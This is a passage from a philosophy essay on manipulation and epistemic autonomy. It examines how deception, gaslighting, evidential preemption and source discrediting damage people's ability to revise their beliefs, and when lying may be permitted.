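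The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies to Buss. One is that someone with false information is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen, so she loses autonomy in some sense even if her values and ability to reason are intact. The other is that manipulation that lovers would agree to isn't wrongful. Buss could answer the first reply that ordinary ignorance also makes people less able to achieve their ends, and nobody thinks a traveller loses her autonomy when the timetable is out of date. This answer seems right about Tom and Anna, because Anna chose to buy the train ticket on a false assumption and could reconsider her spending when the reminder came.

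Ruth chooses too, and nobody makes her throw the reminder away. But people govern their lives by choosing, seeing how things turn out and choosing again, and this goes well only if they can find out what happened after each choice. Ruth can still change her mind, but the banks, her friends and the newspapers can no longer give her a reason to.

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025), a paper on the algorithms that select what people see on social media, gives an account of autonomy that allows for this. Graff argues that autonomy requires the capacity to act for normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count in favour of an action. It also requires that a person's reasons fit her wider commitments and plans. An influence can threaten the first requirement by getting people to act on things that aren't reasons, or by eroding the capacities they need to recognise reasons.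 Tom gave Anna something that wasn't a reason, whereas Victor eroded Ruth's capacity to recognise reasons. Ruth's choices from then on are less her own, even though she still makes them.

Buss's claim about what an autonomous person would accept also depends on whether that person can still discover the truth. A woman may not mind if an admirer hides his faults for a month, since she will discover them if she goes on seeing him. A patient who keeps reading frightening medical forums could even ask her husband to make her permanently distrust them, as long as she goes on trusting her doctor. But if she agreed to lose the ability to assess any source, she could not discover that this was a mistake, and it is hard to think of any goal that would make agreeing reasonable.

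Buss's caution still has some merit. If Ruth has lost her autonomy, other people may feel entitled to manage her affairs, and they may feel the same about anyone who grew up in a closed sect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar worry from Sarah Skwire, who suspects that George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call various sales practices manipulative in *Phishing for Phools* because they think the customers' choices are irrational. It is better to treat Ruth's loss as a matter of degree. She governs her life less well than she used to, but she still has the right to run it.

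So Buss's objection works against the claim that any successful lie violates autonomy, but it fails when the deceiver damages the victim's ability to revise beliefs, unless autonomy is only the ability to choose.

### The victim's own agency, and her other rights

Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong partly because the victim can still choose. The manipulator takes over her capacity to act for reasons and turns it against itself, so that it serves his ends. Renzo writes that the capacity is "not extinguished, but exploited". Renzo considers this a special form of using someone as a means. Even a manipulator who wants his victim to achieve her own goals uses her in this way, because he doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue them.

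This describes Ruth's situation well. Victor doesn't need to hide the bank's letters, because she throws them away herself. The account is less convincing for someone who has come to think that all sources are worthless. A deceiver might want this if he only needs her to give up and do nothing. But he has then disabled her capacity to respond to reasons rather than exploited it, which is more like injuring her than using her. Tom also exploits Anna's reasoning, so Renzo's account doesn't by itself show that Victor has done a different kind of wrong.

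Noggle has a simpler explanation, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Yet people often feel violated when they learn that someone has manipulated them, and they don't usually feel that way about a mistake.

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong because it is manipulation. On her view, a manipulator who acts wrongly does so because he infringes some other right, as a swindler infringes his victims' property rights. To defend this, she needs to identify an infringed right in every clearly wrongful case, and there should be independent grounds for thinking that right exists. The lucky version of Ruth's story is difficult for Gibert, because if Victor infringes any right of Ruth's there, it must be one that concerns her mind.

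Gibert could accept that there is such a right. She would then agree that damaging someone's ability to correct their beliefs is wrong even when it involves no theft, injury or broken promise, and would deny only that "manipulation" is the right name for what makes it wrong. Her disagreement with the others would therefore matter less here than it seems to.

### A right against mental interference

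Thomas Douglas defends roughly this kind of right in *Protecting Minds* (2026). He thinks everyone has a right against interference with their mind, just as they have one against interference with their body.

Douglas's first argument describes cases in which someone influences another person's mind in a way that seems wrong, and argues that a right against mental interference best explains the wrong. For example, in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, a blog post about the book, Douglas (2026) imagines slipping a mood-boosting drug into a gloomy person's coffee. The drug makes the person feel better, and no one has told a lie, but most people would still object. His second argument starts from self-ownership. If people own themselves, they own their minds, and so have a right against mental interference.

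The first argument works only if there is no better explanation of the cases, and Gibert would ask for an independent reason to believe in the right. Self-ownership might provide one, but it is controversial, and it doesn't settle what counts as interference, since people change each other's minds just by talking.

Douglas therefore holds that the right covers only some of the actions that alter mental states through processes "insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration". According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), the alteration must also be significant. The clearest infringements physically change how someone's brain works without their consent. Douglas also includes subliminal images and some kinds of conditioning, such as the use of loot boxes (packages of random prizes in computer games).

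One way to apply the test is to ask whether the process would have gone differently if the reasons had been different. The drug in the coffee would have cheered the person up whether or not there was anything to be cheerful about. Anna, by contrast, took Tom's word about the bill as evidence, and she wouldn't have believed him if she had just seen a final demand on the doormat. Her thinking was sensitive to reasons, although Tom had given her a bad one. On this reading, an ordinary lie isn't mental interference.

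A broader reading would include the speaker in the process. Tom would have said the same thing whether or not he had paid, so Anna's belief didn't depend on whether he had. But an honest fanatic would also repeat his opinions whatever the evidence, and it is implausible that he infringes the rights of everyone who believes him. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) leaves the question a little more open, since it treats the right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons. One could say that Tom denied Anna this, because what he gave her only looked like a reason. But the paper contrasts rational argument with drugs, and a lie is much more like a bad argument than like a drug.

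On the narrower reading, Victor's true stories are even further from mental interference than Tom's lie. Each story was some evidence about banks, and Ruth treated it as evidence. If hearing so many of them changed her beliefs more than they justified, the excess may have been insensitive to reasons, but the rest of the effect wasn't. Yet Victor has left her unable to respond to good evidence from almost anyone. If he had done this in an afternoon with a drug, it would obviously infringe Douglas's right. The test concerns how a change comes about, not the state in which it leaves the person, so it classifies two actions with the same result differently.

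Someone could extend the right to cover any influence that leaves a person insensitive to reasons. It would then cover Victor, but perhaps also parents who raise their children to distrust everyone outside their church. Many people think parents are entitled to do that, or at least that no one is entitled to stop them. Anyone who extended the right would have to explain when such influence is permissible.

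Douglas's discussion of the importance of mental states is more helpful. He thinks the wrongness of an interference may depend on how important the affected state is, and that a state can be important because many others depend on it. His example is his own belief that the scientific method is a reliable guide to the truth. On this view, a drug that destroyed Ruth's trust in honest sources would wrong her more than one that made her believe a single bill was paid, even if neither ever cost her any money. This gives us a reason that doesn't rely on harm to judge damage to her capacity to correct her beliefs more harshly than a planted belief, though it makes the difference one of degree.

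Douglas is unsure whether later effects should count too. If the person who drank the coffee cheers up and then develops a passion for model trains, it isn't clear whether the new passion makes the interference worse. In Ruth's case, counting later effects risks counting the same thing twice, since her trust in sources is important because other beliefs depend on it.

### Epistemic autonomy and other people

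Epistemic autonomy is governing one's own beliefs. Whether Victor also attacks Ruth's autonomy depends on whether autonomy requires independence. Cardiff University's *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (2020) describes a common picture of autonomy that combines self-governance with self-reliance. If this picture is right, Victor attacks Ruth's autonomy only by making her depend on him.

Few philosophers defend independence in such a pure form. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* describes the autonomous person as a good "epistemic executive", who does intellectual work herself but relies on others when appropriate. *Against Intellectual Autonomy* (Levy 2023) surveys the debate and reports several reasons for valuing some independence. Groups may be more reliable when their members don't simply defer to each other. Jonathan Matheson argues that someone who has thought a question through can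 handle an apparent objection better than someone who accepted the answer on trust, because she knows whether the answer already takes the objection into account. Others hold that a creature whose beliefs were formed entirely by other people would lack the dignity of a rational being.

Levy thinks people can have all these benefits without an ideal of autonomy. He compares the term to an imaginary virtue called "shouting down", whose admirers insist that it mostly means listening respectfully and shouting only when the occasion demands. The name would still encourage people to shout. He thinks praise of intellectual autonomy similarly lends support to those who tell others to "do your own research" and ignore the experts. His evidence is that educated people usually mock those who give this advice as hypocrites who haven't done any research, and don't question the ideal itself. He has no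 survey to support this impression, but his main point, that most of what anyone knows came from somebody else, doesn't depend on it.

Levy's replacement is "intellectual interdependence", the disposition to think with and consult other people. He takes the term from Heather Battaly, who thinks people need both virtues because someone can fail at one without failing at the other. Her example is a woman who firmly believes that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. She is too ready to make up her own mind, but there is nobody she should have consulted, because nobody else knows either. Levy argues that interdependence alone is enough if people respond intelligently to what others tell them.

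In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, Carter and Levy (2026) argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. People govern their beliefs and attention partly through relationships and institutions. In an earlier book, Carter argued that knowledge itself requires autonomy. In *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of that book, Tweedt explains that Carter thought a person's knowledge must come about through her and not because an external device compels her to believe something. The two positions are compatible because a patient can depend on a radiologist to explain a scan without being compelled to believe anything.

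Depending on others well is difficult, though. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy*, a description of the research project behind the book, gives the example of lockdowns during the pandemic. Health authorities cited experts, and so did the people who opposed them. Most people couldn't settle the matter by doing their own research, so they had to decide whom to rely on. Jesús Vega-Encabo, whose view Levy describes, thinks autonomy consists especially in deciding when to defer to others and when to think something through alone. Victor has interfered with these decisions. Ruth still makes them, but bases them on what he has taught her about everyone else.

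If autonomy requires well-placed dependence, wrecking a person's trustworthy sources is an attack on her autonomy, even if her opinion of them doesn't change. Suppose a businessman buys a town's reliable newspaper and dismisses the careful reporters, but keeps the name and the familiar columns. The readers don't notice, so they trust the paper as much as before, and they reason as well as before. On the independence view they have lost some information but no autonomy, while on Carter and Levy's view they have lost part of what they used to govern their beliefs.

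Carter and Levy's view seems to imply that people also lose some autonomy whenever a good doctor retires or a library shortens its hours. A defender of independence will object to this implication, but it isn't absurd. The retiring doctor leaves her patients less able to manage their beliefs about their health, though she wrongs nobody because she had no duty to keep working. The businessman does wrong his readers, because he uses the trust that other people earned. How much autonomy they lose depends on whether they can notice that the paper has got worse and turn to a better one. Readers who can are in Anna's position, but if he has bought all the other papers too, their position is much closer to Ruth's.

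### Persuading with the truth while withholding evidence

People who care about someone's autonomy still want to persuade them. McKenna (2024) argues in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* that persuaders often face a conflict between changing someone's mind rationally and staying within the limits that separate persuasion from manipulation. The conflict is especially hard to resolve when a persuader says nothing false, believes her conclusion, and leaves out a fact because she thinks it would mislead.

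The philosopher Hugh Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives the example of a woman who is discussing abortion with a man. She is firmly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against her position, and she thinks he would be mistaken to do so. She therefore avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and sets five conditions for it:

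1. The persuader is trying to convince the listener of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it will mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Breakey thinks this is usually wrong, for three reasons that all concern autonomy. The listener hasn't consented, and the persuader couldn't ask for his consent without spoiling the effect. She also fails to respect him as a thinker, because she substitutes her judgment of the evidence for his without telling him. And she interferes with how he runs his own life, since he will act on the belief and many people want to make up their own minds as well as be right. She may also be wrong, and by withholding the awkward fact she loses the chance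 to hear what he would have made of it.

The fifth condition excludes many cases. Nobody expects a salesman to list the advantages of a rival's car, and a scientist needn't bring up every conspiracy theory about her subject. Someone with five minutes to speak may spend them on what she thinks are the best arguments. The difficult cases arise when the two sides expect different things. A man whose best friend sells cars may assume the friend will be frank with him. A doctor who recommends a treatment may think of herself as an advocate for it, while her patient assumes she will mention whatever he would want to know.

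Breakey considers the reply that advertisers routinely influence people with jingles and attractive models, and few people mind much. He answers that a customer can step back from a jingle and think about the product, whereas the persuader has interfered with the listener's thinking itself. A second reply is that the listener could look for the evidence himself. Breakey points out that the victim of a lie could do so too, but neither knows there is anything to look for. A third reply is that true beliefs matter more than how people come by them. Breakey accepts this only for rare, high-stakes emergencies.

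Whether rational manipulation damages a person's ability to correct his beliefs is a separate question. Suppose the listener starts at even odds and gives the persuader's argument a likelihood ratio of 9. His confidence rises to 90%. He would have given the fact she left out a ratio of 1/9, so if she had told him everything, he would have stayed at 50%. But she hasn't taught him to dismiss that fact, so when he comes across it, he will return to 50%. His belief is therefore easy to correct, unlike Ruth's beliefs, which are almost impossible to shift.

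The omission can do lasting damage if he finds out that it was deliberate. If he then dismisses her whole argument because she may have left out other things too, his confidence in her conclusion drops to 10%, lower than if she had been frank. Breakey expects people in this position to feel resentment and to trust the persuader less, even when she is otherwise a good source. A doctor who hides a rare side effect so that a patient will accept a vaccine risks losing his trust in everything she tells him afterwards. An omission also does damage if the persuader is the listener's only source, because he may never learn the fact.

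The sincere and careful Victor could be a rational manipulator too. Suppose he knows of several banks with spotless records but thinks they are just better at hiding what they do. He doesn't mention them to Ruth because he fears she would draw the wrong conclusion. If Breakey is right, he wrongs her after all, since she assumed her partner was telling her what he knew. He could have told her about those banks and explained why he distrusted them, and then she could have disagreed.

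## Attacks on self-trust and on trust in others

Victor turned Ruth against everyone except himself, but he never questioned her memory or judgment, and she went on trusting both. A gaslighter attacks that trust. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's play *Gas Light* (1938) and its 1944 film adaptation. In the film, Gregory has married Paula to get at jewels hidden in her attic. When he lights the attic lamps to search, the gaslights in the rest of the house dim. Paula notices this and hears footsteps overhead, but Gregory tells her that she is imagining things. He also makes it look as though she has been moving and stealing objects, until she no longer trusts her own mind.

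### Threats and fabricated evidence

The philosopher Kate Abramson gave a detailed moral account of gaslighting in a 2014 article, *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting*. She thinks gaslighters can't bear even the possibility of disagreement from certain people, usually those close to them. An ordinary bully is satisfied when his wife stops arguing, but a gaslighter wants her to have "nowhere left to stand from which to disagree". He gets this by making demands and backing them with threats.

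One of Abramson's examples is from the film *Pat and Mike* (1952). Pat, a golfer, has just lost a close tournament, and her fiancé Collier tells her that she has worked long enough and should marry him sooner. When she says she needs time to think it over, he tells her not to "think it under" and opens his newspaper. He talks to her as if she were a child and lets her see that he may withdraw his affection, but he gives her no evidence that she is a poor judge of her own life.

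Abramson returned to the subject in her book *On Gaslighting* (2024). In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books piece *I suppose I must have*, she says that the gaslighter wants his target's protests to sound like rants or paranoia. The more he succeeds, the less she can tell anyone anything, and this wrongs her whatever she ends up believing.

Abramson therefore thinks it is a mistake to analyse gaslighting in terms of evidence. In her view, "That's crazy" isn't testimony for the victim to weigh, and if it were, the threats would be unnecessary. Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, accepts most of her account but not this part. Gregory does give Paula evidence about her reliability, though he fabricates it. Even Collier needs more than threats, because while they might control what a woman does and make her say that she was wrong, she will believe it only if she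 thinks he sees the situation better than she does.

Spear compares the victim's position to a disagreement between epistemic peers, who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning, such as two friends who split a restaurant bill and get different totals. In gaslighting, the two people disagree about whether the victim can think clearly. She can't settle this by testing her own mind, because she would have to use her mind to do it.

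Gaslighting depends on the victim's trust, as Spear argues, and an example with invented numbers shows how quickly it can work. Suppose Paula thinks there is a 1% chance that her senses are failing and a 1% chance that Gregory is lying or badly mistaken. She sees the lights dim, and he says they didn't. One of them must be at fault, and she had thought both faults equally likely, so her probability that her senses are failing rises to about 50%. Then she finds his watch in her bag and can't remember putting it there. She thinks this is ten times as likely if her mind is failing as if Gregory is at fault, so she is now about 91% sure that the trouble is with her, though she has made no mistake in her reasoning. If a stranger had contradicted her about the lights, and she had thought him 10% likely to be lying or mistaken, her probability that her senses were failing would have risen only to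 about 9%.

Spear proposes a rule that people in this position should give up general trust in their own minds only because of evidence that their minds are unreliable, and never to save a marriage or a job. He argues that all their other judgments, including the judgment that the marriage is worth saving, come from the same mind. Pat would break the rule if fear of losing Collier led her to think herself incompetent. Paula might not, because Gregory's evidence could be good enough to make her self-doubt reasonable.

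Spear therefore says that victims are partly responsible for giving in if they had sufficient reason to trust themselves and were able to recognise it. He adds that many victims aren't able to, and that the gaslighter is no less to blame either way. Abramson's remark that nobody decides to go along with gaslighting suggests that Spear still expects too much of victims. By the time a victim could apply his rule, she may already doubt that she can apply it correctly.

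Real gaslighters often combine threats and evidence. Scientific American's *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality* describes a woman it calls "Selah", whose ex-husband questioned her sanity for years. He told her that she needed medication and that her family thought she was unstable, and he once called a mental health crisis team to the house, claiming that she was suicidal. His claim about her family gave her both apparent evidence that she was unstable and a reason not to ask them about it.

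### Gaslighting without meaning to

Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* (2023), starts from the choice a victim faces. In the play, where the couple are called Jack and Bella, Bella can believe Jack and conclude that she can't tell what is happening in her own home, or she can refuse to believe him and conclude that he isn't to be trusted, which will probably destroy the marriage. She would face this dilemma whatever Jack intended, so Kirk-Giannini thinks people can gaslight someone without meaning to.

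A case that Abramson made well known seems to support him. A graduate student told her fellow students that people in her field of philosophy ignored her because of her gender. They asked for examples and argued that she had misinterpreted or overreacted to each one. Philosophers commonly treat this as gaslighting, though it isn't clear from the story what the other students were trying to do.

On Kirk-Giannini's original definition, A gaslights B about a claim when four conditions hold:

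1. A intentionally communicates the claim to B.
2. B knows, and A is in a position to know, that if the claim is true, B has good reason to think she lacks some basic competence, such as the ability to see or remember things correctly.
3. A doesn't have a true and well-founded belief in the claim, and doesn't have one that B lacks the competence either.
4. B gives A's word significant weight.

The word "basic" was meant to exclude ordinary disagreements. A palaeontologist who tells a colleague that her theory about the dinosaurs is implausible isn't gaslighting her. Hill (2024), in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*, tested the definition on variants of the graduate student's story. In one, the student relies on her experience and her peers rely on statistics, and at first it looks as if she might be gaslighting them. Hill allows that Kirk-Giannini can avoid this result, because the student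 is questioning only her peers' grasp of advanced statistics, which isn't basic. But that reply causes a problem in another variant, where the student supports her complaint with complicated statistics. Her peers know she is right, but they tell her that women are incapable of advanced statistical reasoning, and she begins to wonder whether this is true. They are surely gaslighting her, even though they haven't questioned any basic competence.

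Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, concedes the point and drops the word "basic". His test is now whether the claim, if true, would be strong evidence of incompetence. Competent palaeontologists often make mistakes about extinctions, so one error is weak evidence. But people with working eyesight don't mistake a yellow vase for a blue one in good light, so telling someone she has done so even once is a serious challenge to her competence.

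He leaves open how strong the evidence has to be. One could measure its strength by the ratio of how probable the alleged mistake is if she is incompetent to how probable it is if she is competent. The ratio might be 2 for a difficult calculation and 1,000 for the vase. If ten unrelated mistakes each have a ratio of 2, their ratios multiply to about 1,000, so a long series of small corrections can challenge someone as strongly as one outrageous denial. The graduate student wrote of an "accumulation of small incidents". A definition applied to one claim at a time will tend to miss this cumulative effect.

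### Telling someone that her judgment is impaired

Sometimes a friend has to tell a woman that she keeps forgetting things and ought to see a doctor. To her this may feel just like gaslighting, because it sets her trust in herself against her trust in him. Under Kirk-Giannini's third condition, he isn't gaslighting her if his belief is true and well founded.

But the condition has odd results. A careful doctor who relies on a misleading test and wrongly tells a patient that she has dementia meets all four conditions, because the doctor's belief is false. Few people would call the doctor a gaslighter, and on Abramson's view she isn't one, because she has no wish to silence the patient. A daughter, meanwhile, might know that her father's memory is failing and invent an incident to get him to a clinic. She deceives him, but she isn't gaslighting him on this definition, because she knows that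 he lacks the competence.

Good intentions don't reliably rule out gaslighting. Bagnoli (2023) holds in *Normative Isolation* that gaslighters dominate their victims by undermining their self-respect and forcing them to acquiesce, and that some gaslighters come to believe their own lie that they do this for the victim's sake.

A more useful difference is whether the speaker leaves the listener able to check what he says. Spear describes a legitimate challenge, in which qualified doctors diagnose early Alzheimer's disease and trusted relatives support the diagnosis by citing particular incidents. He adds that the patient should distrust herself only as far as the evidence supports. Someone who is losing her memory may still be an excellent judge of character. So an honest friend will tell her which ability he is worried about, give examples, and be glad if she asks somebody else, whereas Gregory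 isolates Paula from other people.

A gaslighter can fake the examples, but he can't easily fake an independent second opinion. He might still recruit other people, or they might join in unprompted. Adkins, in *Gaslighting by Crowd*, argues that gaslighting in public places such as offices relies on reinforcement from others. So getting a second opinion isn't a perfect test. But the mistaken doctor does much less damage than Gregory because her patient can get another medical test.

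### Evidential preemption

Victor targeted Ruth's trust in other people. The simplest form of this is what Begby calls evidential preemption, in which a speaker asserts something and warns the audience about what others will say. One of Begby's examples is the American commentator Bill O'Reilly, who said in 2015 that wages had fallen under President Obama. O'Reilly told his audience that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines and the high cost of doing business.

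Begby thinks it can be rational to let such a warning neutralise what the others say. His argument, in *Evidential Preemption*, and the later book chapter, goes roughly as follows:

1. If a hearer is justified in taking a speaker's word for a claim, she is also justified in trusting his assessment of the evidence about it.
2. The warning is part of that assessment. It tells her that he knows what others will say and that it doesn't change the answer.
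3. So if she rationally accepts the claim, she can't accept it and refuse the warning.
4. When the contrary evidence arrives, she has already taken it into account, so it shouldn't change her mind.

If this is right, a manipulator can exploit a perfectly reasonable person. Begby calls this "epistemic grooming". People who grow up in a cult may have nothing wrong with their intellectual character.

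Butzer can accept that the contrary evidence changes little when it arrives. But he denies an assumption behind the third step, that the warning leaves the hearer's trust in the speaker unchanged. The news that other people disagree is itself evidence against the claim, and she should count it as soon as she hears it.

They disagree most clearly about a hearer who has good reason to trust Smith and knows only that Jones seems sincere. Suppose she starts at even odds on a claim, gives Smith's word a likelihood ratio of 9, and would give Jones's word a ratio of 3. Smith affirms the claim and Jones later denies it.

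| | After Smith speaks | After Jones denies the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith gives no warning | 90% | 75% |
| Smith warns her about Jones, on Begby's view | 90% | 90% |
| Smith warns her about Jones, on Butzer's view | 75% | 75% |

Butzer is right if Smith says only that Jones will disagree. Begby also argues that evidence has less effect when the hearer expects it, but the effect depends on why she expects it. Jones's denial is no evidence against the claim if he would have made it whether or not the claim was true. Smith's prediction alone gives her no reason to think Jones would do that, but telling her that Jones is paid to deny the claim does. She should then stay 90% confident, as long as she is right to believe Smith about Jones.

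Begby calls this second kind of warning "source discrediting". Victor used it on Ruth, but Butzer sets it aside at the start of his paper. So Butzer's argument doesn't show that Ruth was wrong to accept what Victor taught her about the banks, unless she already had reason to trust Victor less.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised a different objection. In his example, a coin toss decides which of two equally good experts a person meets first, and each expert is ready to warn her against the other. It would be absurd for the coin toss to determine what she ought to believe. Begby agrees about this case but doesn't accept that the order of evidence never matters, particularly when some of it is higher-order evidence. People can at least use Kelly's case to ask themselves whether they would now believe the opposite if the other side had reached them first. Someone who grew up in a cult might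 have to answer yes, even if each step that led her to her beliefs was reasonable.

Begby also points out that preemption can protect people who can't assess all the evidence for themselves. A bank may warn a customer that someone will phone her, claim to be from its fraud department and ask her to move her savings. When the call comes, she is right to hang up, however convincing the caller is, because a swindler would say her account was in danger whether or not it was. The bank has discredited one kind of phone call, and she can check its warning by ringing the number on her card, whereas Victor discredited almost everyone, including the people Ruth could have checked with.

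### Echo chambers and faked trustworthiness

Nguyen's distinction between bubbles and echo chambers depends on the same point. Hearing the missing voices may be enough to correct people in a bubble, but it may only make things worse for people in an echo chamber. If their leader has predicted that outsiders will attack him, every attack seems to prove him right. Butzer thinks it would be absurd to trust a passer-by more because she correctly predicted that somebody would disagree with her about abortion law. Anyone could have predicted that. But people can easily make this mistake about a leader they already admire.

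The leader needs his followers' trust before any of this can work. Porter's *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness* (2024) describes how someone who doesn't deserve trust can get it from people who are reasonably careful. Porter relies on a 1995 review by Mayer and colleagues, which found that people look for ability, benevolence and integrity when deciding whom to trust. A manipulator can fake all three. He can seem benevolent by telling his audience that only they are clever enough to see the truth, and principled by telling stories about what he has given up for his principles.

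Porter's most instructive examples are of faked ability. In 2015 the American broadcaster Alex Jones claimed that the US government had used bombs that turn people gay on its own troops. He told new listeners to search for "pentagon tested gay bomb". Anyone who did would find articles in the Guardian and elsewhere confirming that the US military had looked into such a weapon, though not that anybody had used one. The listener had now checked an outlandish claim and found some support for it. The Flat Earth Society similarly teaches visitors a calculation that supposedly shows nobody on the Michigan coast could photograph Chicago if the earth were round, and then shows them such a photograph.

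These people do check, which is normally how a person finds out that a source is bad, but Jones has chosen the story they check. Whether he was usually right or usually wrong, he would pick one that a search seems to confirm, so they learn almost nothing about his reliability when the search confirms it. They would learn much more by checking a dozen of his claims chosen at random.

Porter thinks that fact-checking often fails with people who have come to trust a manipulator. If the BBC contradicts Jones, his followers conclude that the BBC is unreliable. Porter's evidence is mixed, however. He cites a 2010 study in which some corrections strengthened the false belief, but also a 2017 study in which Donald Trump's supporters believed his false statements less after a correction. So he explains why a correction might fail but doesn't show that it usually does.

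Porter's alternative is "trust undercutting", or attacking the manipulator's credibility, for instance by showing that Jones doesn't care about his audience. Victor did the same kind of thing to the banks. The justification depends on the critic being right that Jones doesn't deserve the trust. Porter hopes that Jones's former followers would then find better sources, though he admits there is no guarantee, and they might instead decide that everybody is a fraud.

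### Can a politician gaslight a whole public?

Rietdijk, in *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting*, thinks politicians can do to a public much of what Gregory did to Paula. She describes three tactics: discrediting critics, denying plain facts, and spreading rival stories, as the Russian government did after Flight MH17 was shot down. Jair Bolsonaro used the first tactic as president of Brazil, when he fired the head of the agency that had reported how fast the Amazon was shrinking and said the numbers were meant to harm the country's reputation.

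This attack on trust in others can also damage self-trust, as Rietdijk argues using an idea from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Someone who becomes convinced that the institutions she relied on are corrupt also has to conclude that she was a poor judge of whom to rely on. If Ruth trusted her bank for twenty years and now thinks it was cheating her throughout, she has a reason to doubt her judgment of people. That doubt should extend to her trust in Victor, though he is unlikely to point this out.

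Rietdijk admits that the comparison has weak points. The politician has no personal relationship with his victims, and he usually wants to win votes or escape blame rather than make them doubt themselves. Some citizens become more confident when he attacks their opponents, but Rietdijk treats them as accomplices whose certainty makes other citizens feel more alone. She also grants that a person who hears five stories about a plane crash may do best to suspend judgment about it, but she replies that doubt about one subject can spread to others.

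This last claim is a prediction about how people react, and she has no measurements to support it. It would also be difficult to test, because a citizen who says she no longer knows what to believe may have lost faith in her own judgment, or may think that everybody is lying to her. Only the first citizen is in Paula's position, since the second may be very sure of herself.

Abramson has complained that people use "gaslighting" too broadly. According to *On Gaslighting*, Publishers Weekly's review of her book, she rejects "structural gaslighting", the idea that social structures can gaslight people. This doesn't rule out Rietdijk's view, because a president is a person, not a structure. But a president doesn't need any particular citizen to agree with him, while Gregory and Collier each need one woman to accept their opinion of her. Rietdijk replies that the label matters less than the loss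 of self-trust, which is fair, but that loss still needs evidence.

### Wronged as a knower

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that a person suffers "in her capacity as a knower". One form, testimonial injustice, happens when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice, as when a white juror doubts a Black witness because of his race. The other, hermeneutical injustice, happens when people can't make sense of their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. A wife in 1900 whose husband treated her as Gregory treats Paula had no word for what he was doing. *Are you gaslighting me?* points out that having the word doesn't make victims immune, but it lets them name the practice as unjust.

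Testimonial injustice doesn't fit Paula's case very well. Gregory knows that she saw the lights dim, so he isn't underrating her out of prejudice. Abramson objects that a gaslighter wants to create a situation in which his victim has no credibility to assess, more than he wants to give her too little. Spear leaves open whether this is testimonial injustice, but he thinks it is plainly an injustice in Fricker's general sense, because Gregory attacks Paula's idea of herself as someone who can know things.

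The general sense may be too broad, though. Tom's lie kept Anna from knowing whether he had paid the bill, so in a way he also wronged her as a knower. To pick out something that ordinary liars don't do, Fricker's phrase has to mean damage to the capacity itself. Gregory and Victor damage different parts of it. Paula loses confidence in what she sees and remembers. Ruth keeps that confidence but loses nearly everything she could have learned from other people, which may well be the greater loss.

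A person can also be harmed as a knower without changing her mind. Blog of the APA's *On Epistemic Domination* (2025) considers someone who believes a scientific claim while a party with power over her sources floods her with misleading evidence against it. She keeps her belief, but it may now be less justified. Suppose Paula had likewise gone on believing that the lights dimmed. She would have been right, and Gregory would have failed to deceive her about them. On the first evening, seeing them dim was reason enough to believe it, but now she would have to weigh what she saw against his denials and the watch in her bag. If that left her with too little reason to count as knowing that the lights dimmed, he would have taken that knowledge from her even though her belief stayed true.

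## When deception may be permitted

Most people who think deception is wrong make exceptions. They would lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding, and they accept ambushes in war, bluffing at poker, insincere compliments on a bad haircut and some psychological experiments that deceive their subjects. In these cases the deceiver usually gives someone a false belief about one thing. A reason that justifies this may not justify damaging the person's ability to correct her beliefs, the way Victor damaged Ruth's.

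### The murderer and the hidden friend

A householder's friend is hiding in the house from a man who means to kill him. The man, with his sword drawn, asks the householder whether the friend is there. Philosophers call this case the murderer at the door, though Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, points out that Kant's version has no door. He also explains that the householder can't just keep quiet, because the man will kill the householder too unless he answers yes or no.

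In the eighteenth century, Samuel Johnson expressed the common view that people need to be able to rely on each other's word, but that there are exceptions. A householder may lie to protect a man he is hiding because he is "under a previous obligation not to betray a man to a murderer". The introduction to Timmermann's 2025 book *Kant and the Supposed Right to Lie* quotes Johnson and traces the case back to Augustine, whose model was a bishop who would neither lie nor hand over the man he was hiding, even under torture.

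Kant held that a householder may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for the householder's friend. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), he admits that the lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he argues that it wrongs mankind, because a liar does what he can to make people stop believing declarations in general, and all contracts depend on that belief. He adds that a liar is responsible for whatever follows. If the friend has slipped out unseen and the householder says he isn't in, the householder must answer for the death if the murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him.

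Few philosophers accept this. Timmermann calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. A single lie to a murderer doesn't make anybody stop believing in contracts. But Kant's reason applies much better to deception that teaches someone to distrust all evidence, because it does destroy trust in declarations, at least for that person. So one can reject Kant's verdict on the lie to the murderer and still think he described a serious wrong.

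Shiffrin takes a middle position. Listeners may normally presume that speakers mean what they say. She thinks this presumption lapses when the murderer asks the householder where his victim is, because anyone who told him would be helping with the crime. But it does not lapse altogether, and the householder may not lie about matters that bear on the murderer's making amends, which might include whether he would get a fair trial if he gave himself up. As Simpson describes her view, the householder also may not invent an elaborate story or pretend to help the murderer while secretly working against him.

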